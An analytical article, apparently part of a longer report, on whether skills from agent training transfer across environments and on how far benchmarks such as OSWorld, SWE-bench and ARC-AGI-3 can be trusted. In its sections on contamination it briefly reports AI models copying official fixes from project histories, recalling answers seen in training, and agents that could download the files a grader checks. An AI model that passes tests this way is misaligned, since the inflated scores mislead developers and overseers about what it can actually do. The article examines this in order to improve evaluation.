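The 18.3-point loss in WebShop after BabyAI training is harder to explain. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on it. But the 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points. TextCraft was also the best training environment for the 7B model but the worst for the 3B model, whose scores in other environments fell by an average of 0.7 points after TextCraft training. Each score averages eight attempts per test task, which reduces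 noise in the test but doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs, so the reversals could be due to model size or chance.

### Difficulty, sequences and mixtures

Skill carried over much better between difficulty levels. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. After the model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

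They also tried training on easy tasks first, hard tasks first, or a mix of both. Easy-first training beat hard-first in nine of the ten combinations of model and environment. But it was the best of all five schedules, including easy-only and hard-only, in five of the ten, and it always scored within 3.5 points of mixed training.

In another experiment, the 7B model trained in one environment and then in a second. Across the 20 possible sequences, its score in the first environment fell by about 2 points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture of them. This is useful for a developer who adds environments over time, but it doesn't show how the model would do in unfamiliar ones, since none of the five was held out.

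The two-environment sequences leave three environments for testing. Held-out scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment, so the second environment added very little on average. Individual results varied widely. Training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 24 points, while training on ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score by 17.

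The order of training environments could also matter. The TextCraft score was 15.6 points higher after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA than after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better environment to start with, which would fit the results on difficulty.

### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results with an 8B Llama model in four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). Llama almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate expert attempts there, along with some of its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning, each in a single environment. The table shows each copy's success rates in the other three.

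| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All 12 held-out scores fell. Liu and colleagues rank SciWorld as the least damaging training environment, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld.

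They explain the ranking by how much information the agent has to process and how much planning the tasks require. They measure the first by the average length of an observation and the second by the average length of an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Sokoban has long observations (3,114 characters) and long attempts (44.0 steps). WebShop has long observations but shorter attempts (33.9 steps), and ALFWorld has short observations (1,572 characters). If a simple routine is enough to succeed, an agent may learn only that routine, but having to pick out relevant details and plan several moves ahead may teach it habits that work elsewhere.

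Realism didn't predict the ranking. The model's SciWorld score fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban training and to 10.0% after ALFWorld training, even though ALFWorld's chores resemble laboratory work far more than a box puzzle does. After twice as much Sokoban training, the score was down to 9.7%.

Four environments are too few to establish the explanation. Of their 24 possible rankings, 5 match the observed one at least as well as the ranking by attempt length does, and 9 match it at least as well as the ranking by observation length does. Adding the two rankings together gives a closer match, with only SciWorld and Sokoban swapped. But ranking the environments by how little the model improved in them matches equally well, with only Sokoban and WebShop swapped, and a model that has changed less may have forgotten less. Liu and colleagues checked this possibility by training for longer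 in SciWorld and Sokoban, which still ranked first and second. They call their evidence indicative, not conclusive.

Changing one property of an environment and leaving the rest alone is a better test. In half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the observations, such as a blue wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. They tried this on the starting model in the table and on another that had skipped imitation training. Of the 15 held-out scores, 11 were higher than without the added details and 3 were lower, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. Only one of the 15 was higher than before reinforcement learning. The method takes little effort and seems worth using, but the experiment tests the value of learning to ignore distractions, which isn't quite the same as the value of an environment full of useful information.

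Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made a larger difference. After ALFWorld training, the model trained to reason before acting passed 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while the one trained without reasoning passed 1.0%, even though both learned ALFWorld well. However, the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it. Liu and colleagues don't give separate starting scores for models working without reasoning, so part of the difference may have existed before training.

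The two studies got conflicting results even when they tested the same pair of environments. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 5.7 points higher on WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' Llama model scored 7.8 points lower. The models came from different families, and the Llama model had already been trained in WebShop, so it had more skill there to lose.

Imitation training also affected how much skill the models lost when they were trained on another environment. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without imitation training, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. The pattern reversed for Sokoban, which the imitation data left out. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with imitation training and barely changed in the other. Imitation training on a broad set of examples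 may therefore help a model keep the skills they cover but make it more likely to lose others.

### From games to other games and to mathematics

DeepMind tested its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in games left out of the agent's training, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and reported that it completed more tasks than the first SIMA. But SIMA 2 uses Gemini and the first SIMA did not, so the improvement could come from Gemini's earlier training, SIMA 2's training on games, or both.

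In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves, then tested them on eight reasoning benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were in mathematics, which is much less like the training games than another game would be.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Before games | After games |
|---|---|---|---|
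| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The games contained no mathematics problems, but they may have taught useful methods. In poker, for example, a model might work out what happens if it folds and what happens if it calls. A language model that classified the written reasoning found this case-by-case analysis in 72% of late-stage games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Playing against an opponent that moved at random didn't improve the scores, so practice with the game's format alone was not enough.

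*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) found a smaller effect with seven kinds of logic puzzle. Training on all of them raised a model's average on mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on just one kind raised the average by at most 2.3 points for six of the kinds, and lowered it by 0.6 points for the seventh, zebra puzzles.

A more useful test compares training on games with other kinds of training. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B Qwen model on 100 game tasks and compared it with models trained on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. It tested all of them on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, which includes algebra, geometry and puzzles. The untrained model scored 56.0%, the programming model 59.0%, the mathematics model 62.3% and the game model 63.5%.

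Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for variation between test problems but not between training runs. The comparison may also favour games, because each training run used 3,200 groups of attempts. Each of the 100 mathematics problems would therefore have come up about 32 times, while a game can start from a new level every time. Changes on two other benchmarks, for competition mathematics and software repair, were inconclusive.

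Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which trained skill carried over. In one, training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games, planning problems and WebShop. In the other, training on visual arcade games improved scores on tests that combine images with mathematics or general knowledge.

### From rebuilding applications to other computer work

*RECREATIONWORLD* tests whether skill at rebuilding running applications transfers to other kinds of computer work. Alibaba had a strong Qwen model attempt these rebuilding tasks and kept 35,000 high-scoring attempts, split equally among Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, Android and the web. It then trained two other Qwen models to imitate these attempts and tested both on five outside benchmarks. Three involve programming, including building games and websites, and two combine programming with using graphical interfaces.

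After training, both models scored higher on all five benchmarks, by up to 17.9 points. They also looked at the output of their own programs more often, which could help in many kinds of software work.

These gains came from imitation, so they don't show what reinforcement learning in the same environments would do. Alibaba measured them from the first version of each model it tested during training, and each test used one attempt per task. The models may also have learned good general habits that they would have picked up from any of the stronger model's work. Alibaba didn't check this by training a model on the same number of examples from another kind of work. Still, gains on five benchmarks are more encouraging than Wang and colleagues' results with reinforcement learning, which helped much less on WebArena's held-out sites than on OSWorld.

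### Other explanations for apparent transfer

An agent can score higher in a new environment without having learned a general skill. It may have learned to format its answers correctly, become familiar with a type of tool, or started to use an ability it already had (elicitation).

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Better formatting | The agent stops writing commands that the environment can't read | Count invalid actions, and train another copy only to produce valid ones |
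| Familiar tools | The agent learns to use search boxes | Rename the commands or replace the search box with a menu |
| Elicitation | The agent checks its work more often, as it could already do if asked | Give the untrained model better instructions and many attempts |
| Contamination | The agent recalls answers it saw before | Test on problems written after the model's training data ends |

Some of these effects are useful. Learning to search well is a real skill, even if it helps only in environments with a search box. But a developer who mistakes better searching for better planning will expect too much of the agent in a program without a search function.

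Testing whether training only elicited skill the model already had requires several attempts per problem. Suppose the untrained model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and the trained model in 80%. The untrained model has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9^16), so training has made the model more reliable, but the result doesn't show that it can solve anything new. If the trained model regularly solves problems that the untrained one never solves in hundreds of attempts, elicitation is a much weaker explanation. The developer should also read some of the successful attempts, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing.

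The results in *SPIRAL* fit elicitation fairly well. Base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained at most 2. Games may have taught the base models to use abilities that ordinary training would also have brought out. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in more than their earlier training, and the reasoning model started with much higher scores, which left it less room to improve.

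*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's outputs much less than supervised fine-tuning did. This is some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more common, but a small overall change could still include a new ability.

Contamination is a particular concern for math tests, because the problems and answers are often public. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination has made some reinforcement-learning results unreliable. If a model was already trained on the test answers, even further training on an unrelated game could raise its score by making it more likely to reproduce them.

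### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some results changed between 3B and 7B. Training on BabyAI or Sokoban may not affect a frontier model in the same way.

Transfer could be either weaker or stronger in large models. They already know how to format a command and use a search box, so they have less to gain from the simplest kinds of transfer, but they may be better at recognizing when a method from one program applies in another. Laboratories also train them on many environments at once, which makes forgetting less of a problem for skills that the mixture covers, but these experiments don't show what happens to the skills it omits.

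The number of training environments may matter most. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, training on two environments transferred barely better than training on one, but we can't infer from that how well training on 1,000 would transfer. In CoinRun, agents had to train on thousands of levels before they could reliably play new ones, and an agent might similarly need to train on hundreds of applications before it learns how to approach an unfamiliar one.

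Outsiders can't test whether a frontier model's skill carries over to new environments, because they don't know which environments its developer trained it on. The developer could leave a whole family of applications, such as accounting software, out of one training run and publish the model's scores on those applications before and after reinforcement learning. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 training environments would show whether skill carries over better when training is more varied, though even one extra training run would be expensive at frontier scale.

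## Checking what a benchmark score measures

Outsiders usually have to judge a model's skill from its published benchmark scores. For example, the larger model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified. A reader who wants to know what that number means can ask six questions, in this order:

1. What do the tasks sample? A score applies to tasks of a certain length in certain software.
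2. Do the tasks need the claimed skill, or can an agent pass them some other way?
3. Is the grader right? It may reject correct work or accept faulty work.
4. Did the tasks or answers leak into the training data, or can the agent look them up during the test?
5. How does the benchmark count a partly finished task?
6. How large is the margin of error?

The margin of error comes last because a precise score is worth little if the tasks test the wrong thing.

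### What OSWorld's tasks require

Epoch AI reviewed 361 OSWorld tasks individually, leaving out the eight that need Google Drive. A typical task, such as filling the background of an open image with green, takes about six actions, and only 5% take more than 50. The tasks all run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and mostly use free programs such as LibreOffice. A score of 72.6% is therefore much stronger evidence of skill at brief jobs in a fairly narrow range of software than of the ability to do an afternoon's work in a company's accounting system.

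Epoch AI also found that an agent can complete about 15% of the benchmark's tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and that in another 30% it can replace much of the work in windows and menus with Python scripts. A five-point rise in a model's total score therefore doesn't show whether the model got better at using graphical programs or at writing Python.

Other tasks mainly test whether the agent can guess what the instruction means. In one, the agent must align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the instruction was clear enough, while the other considered it fatally ambiguous. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. An agent with no skill could therefore score about 8% by declaring every task impossible.

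The model's 72.6% is close to the human score of 72.36% that Xie and colleagues reported for the original OSWorld, but this doesn't mean the model is as good as an office worker. The humans were college students, and Epoch AI suspects that some had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went.

### Errors in OSWorld's grading

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including graders that are too strict and graders that are too lenient. The grader for a car-rental search requires pickup and return at noon, although the instruction doesn't include those times. In another task, the agent is supposed to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, but the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

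Epoch AI found these errors after OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark, came out in July 2025. That update changed most of the instructions and graders, and XLANG Lab has since revised about another 10% of the instructions. These repairs make the benchmark fairer, but they also make progress look faster than it was, because older models were tested on broken tasks that newer models never saw.

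*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged all of them, and two groups of people independently judged 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. In 15.3% of the attempts (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%), the failing score was not the agent's fault. Some of these agents had completed the task, while others had been given an impossible one, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

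Of the 57 OSWorld failures, 10 (17.5%) should have been marked as passes. If the same rate applied to Wang and colleagues' model, 4.8 of the 27.4 points it missed would be due to benchmark errors, and its score would rise to 77.4%. This estimate is rough because the 57 attempts came from three other agent runs. It also leaves out corrections that would lower the score, because Dong and colleagues examined only failures and so couldn't find attempts that passed but should have failed.

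Leaked answers could also make a score too high. OSWorld's tasks and target files are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and an agent with internet access could download the finished file that a grader checks for. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done this and rated the benchmark's contamination risk medium.

### Working out the margin of error

Even with perfect tasks and graders, a score would depend on which tasks the benchmark happened to include and on luck during the attempts. For a pass rate p on n tasks, an approximate 95% interval is:

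p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.726 and n = 360, p(1 − p) is 0.199. Dividing by 360 gives 0.000553, the square root of that is 0.0235, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.046. The score is 72.6% plus or minus 4.6 points, or roughly 68% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%, which is within that range, so the test doesn't show which of the two models is better.

GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. If we treat the two results as independent, its lead over the other model is 6.1 points, plus or minus 6.3, so it could be due to chance. But both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task can be more precise. Suppose GPT-5.5 solved 40 tasks that the other model failed, and failed 18 that the other model solved. The lead is still 6.1 points, or 22 tasks, but the tasks on which the models agree no longer add noise, and the margin of error shrinks to 4.1 points. This is a good reason for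 developers to publish each task's result along with the total.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the reader cares about, which is rarely true. It also leaves out grader errors, leaks and the choice of harness. The standard deviations on leaderboards can account for even less. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results lists a standard deviation of 0.0 next to Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0%, but that score comes from a single run, which can't show how much scores vary between runs.

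### Web agents on live sites

Web agents have appeared much less skilled when researchers changed the test. Mind2Web, an early benchmark, used stored copies of web pages. *WebCanvas* (2024) tested agents on 542 Mind2Web tasks using live websites and found that models that did well on stored pages didn't necessarily do well on live ones. Its best agent, which used GPT-4-turbo, completed 23.1% of the tasks.

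Reported success rates for some web agents were near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that covers 15 websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites and had people grade the results. OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate, at 61%. Three of the others did worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Xue and colleagues attribute this drop to WebVoyager's easy tasks and unreliable grading. Live websites can't explain it, because both benchmarks use them. An agent they built that only runs a Google search and opens a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks but 22% of a sample of their own. The grades WebVoyager gets from a language model also often differed from people's grades. In addition, Xue and colleagues told the six agents not to use Google. The 90% and the 61% therefore come from different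 tasks, rules and graders.

The harness matters as well. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best result on Xue and colleagues' benchmark was 42.3%, from GPT-5 running in SeeAct. GPT-5 is newer than Operator, so its lower score probably reflects the harness or the grading more than the model. (On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.)

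Tasks on live sites also go out of date. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. These web agents' scores are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't measure current agents, but new scores on live websites can have the same problems.

### Partial and full credit on OSWorld 2.0

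Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as a separate, harder benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI then reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The 20.6% and 72.6% figures measure different things, so they don't show that success at long computer tasks more than tripled.

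Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, such as the right amount in a field or the right file attached to a message. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two ways to add them up. If each of N tasks gets a score between 0 and 1:

partial score = 100 × (sum of the task scores) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

Suppose an agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on four tasks. Its average score with partial credit is 70%, but it fully completes only 25% of the tasks. One of the real tasks is an expense claim, much like the Lisbon trip. An agent that filled in everything correctly but didn't submit the claim could get most of the partial credit, even though no one would be reimbursed.

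According to Tabbit, OpenAI's results table labels Astra's 72.6% as a partial score on the "offline set" of a later release. *RSIAgent* reports that this set contains 82 of the 108 tasks.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| What it counts | Tasks with full credit | Average credit per task |
| Tasks | All 108 | Offline set (82) |
| Release | June 24, 2026 | August 8, 2026 |
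| Test conditions | Up to 500 steps | OpenAI's latency simulations |

Opus 4.8's partial score in the same run was 54.8%, which is much more comparable to Astra's partial score of 72.6%, though the tasks and test conditions still differ. We can't work out Astra's full completion rate from its partial score. It could be anywhere from 0%, if Astra fell slightly short on every task, to 72.6%, if it got either full credit or none on each. GPT-5.6 Sol is a safer comparison because OpenAI reports its score, 65.7%, in the same simulations. But the margin of error for a partial score on 82 tasks could be as large as 9.7 points, so Astra's lead over Sol is uncertain without results for each task.

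The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% versus 48.9%) but fully completed fewer tasks (13.0% versus 18.2%). Partial credit helps track progress on long tasks, while full completion is closer to what a user needs if nobody will check and finish the work. However, full completion is more sensitive to grader errors. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, 24% of perfect attempts would fail (1 − 0.99^27). XLANG Lab tries to prevent grader errors by having two people complete each task and by studying the attempts of several agents.

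Here too, it's unclear which skill the tasks need, since GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also gives the agent a separate command-line tool and uses the same Qwen model as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones either.

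### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. By early 2026, the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, so OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

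OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one set of tests fails unless the repair includes a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one problem has tests for three bugs but a description of only one.

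The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so faulty problems were more likely to be among them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and some of the other 362 may be faulty too.

Faults like these lower scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description. This shows that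 they had seen parts of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Some tests were too strict and some prompts were vague or misleading, which makes correct solutions fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4%).

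The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed all 69 with weak tests, it must also have passed at least 36 with other faults. It may have passed those by guessing what the tests required, remembering the official fix or finding it during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

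So we can't correct the 80.3% by adding or subtracting 30 points. Strict tests understate skill, while weak tests and leaked fixes overstate it. These effects may partly cancel in the total, but they can still change the ranking, since a model that has memorized more fixes gains more from them. Rescoring the models without the broken tasks would help, but it wouldn't remove contamination from the sound tasks.

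### When training on the test questions barely helps

A held-out test set can also be less informative than it looks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used GRPO to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on the test questions themselves. They then tested both on the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap is the relative difference between the results:

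gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains healthcare questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
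| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Practising on the exact test questions gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen questions from the same benchmark is no longer enough to show generalization. They support this with three harder tests.

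In one experiment, five models were each trained on MATH problems of a different difficulty level. Their average scores across all levels were nearly the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%. These averages didn't show how much the models differed on the hardest problems, where the model trained on that level beat the average of the others by 9.1 points. On the easiest problems, the corresponding lead was 2.6 points.

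In another, they trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less like the training problems than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set but lost 2.5 on the least similar. That loss amounts to two problems and could be chance. The steady decline in gains across all five sets, which also appeared in a smaller model, is better evidence.

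The last test changed the rules of mathematics, for example by putting addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on the altered ones, and the model sometimes ignored the new rule. This is a weakness, but reinforcement learning may not have caused it, since the model could have had the same habit before that training.

When the gap is near zero, the model may have learned a method that works on every problem of a certain kind, so that training on the test questions can't add much. This is a more favourable explanation than the one Chen and colleagues emphasize. In that case, the held-out questions have shown that the model didn't just memorize its training questions, but they can't show how it would do on a different kind of problem. Such a benchmark tests only the first step on the ladder of generality.

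The result also doesn't make contamination harmless. With GRPO, the model learned only whether its own answers were right. A model that reads an official bug fix during earlier training sees the solution itself, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning, and there the gap was large. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test answers and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training problems. (Both scores are below the original 68.8%, so the fine-tuning also did some damage, which makes the size of this gap hard to interpret.)

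Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with a Llama model and on other question-answering benchmarks, but they didn't test agents in games or office software. In those settings, held-out tasks can still show large gaps, as they did for CoinRun agents trained on only a few levels.

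## ARC-AGI-3: games built to test learning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to test how efficiently an agent learns, which is how he defines intelligence. Each game is a new environment, so the benchmark tests the third step on the ladder of generality instead of the first. In six months, the best score rose from 0.50% to 99.9%. Better models and changes to the harness contributed, and training on similar games may have too.

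### How the games resist practice

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes how its designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. Games can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and some things pursue goals. They can't use letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what players learned in earlier ones.

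The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The designers also tested the games with agents that acted at random. These agents were supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the designers tolerated some lucky wins on first levels.

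Ten members of the public then tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test. The claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

Of the games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and the last 55 are private and used for a competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. According to ARC Prize (2026), one of the competition's leading entrants found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

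ARC Prize made the public and private sets different because the private puzzles in its two earlier benchmarks, which used coloured grids, resembled the public ones. A developer could therefore generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. ARC Prize believes that this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colour code.

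### Counting actions

The benchmark's score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level that the agent completes:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the median for the people who completed the level. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 4%. Official tests stop the agent at about five times the baseline.

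The 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain from an unexpected shortcut. (The formula as printed allows a level score of 132%, while the paper's text puts the maximum at 115%. Either way, no game can score above 100%.)

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. An agent that finishes all six levels with twice as many actions as humans scores 25%. An agent that matches humans on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores higher, at (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. Playing those four levels more efficiently wouldn't raise its score further, because the score is capped at the weighted share of completed levels.

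### From 0.50% to 99.9%

These are official scores on the semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The highest score in March was 0.50%. An agent that matched humans on the easy first level of a six-level game and then got stuck would score 4.8%, so the best models were failing almost immediately. The 0.50% figure comes from a revised version of the paper. At launch, the top score was 0.37%, measured against the second-best of the ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

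ARC Prize had expected AI agents to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. But with the Provider Adapter harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The score counts only actions, so it doesn't reflect this difference in cost.

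### What each harness keeps

At launch, ARC Prize described the benchmark's official test as using no harness, but some software still had to show the model each grid and manage its history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this software made OpenAI's models look worse than they were.

After every action, the software deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but it had to work out much of the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history had room for only about 42 grids, while people take about 50 actions to complete one level in the public games.

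OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings. It estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

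Since September, ARC Prize has reported two scores, one for each of two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model must choose which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much like OpenAI's settings.

Astra scored very differently on the two harnesses at every reasoning setting. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, it did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none. This may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

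### Did the low scores measure poor memory?

OpenAI's experiment and Astra's results both suggest that memory handling was a large part of the problem. But restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's memory raised its score only to 38.3%, and other researchers got much higher scores from the same model on the same 25 games.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tested it in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, where it could write files and run code, and in their own harness. In their harness, the agent writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness can check the program against every past move and use it to search for a plan, all without using any actions. As the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it if a prediction fails. For example, if the agent expects a key to stay orange when it crosses a certain square and the key turns blue, the agent has to revise the program.

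| Harness | What the model can use | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Recent moves and visible notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Past reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Codex | Files and code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the game's rules | 96.7% |

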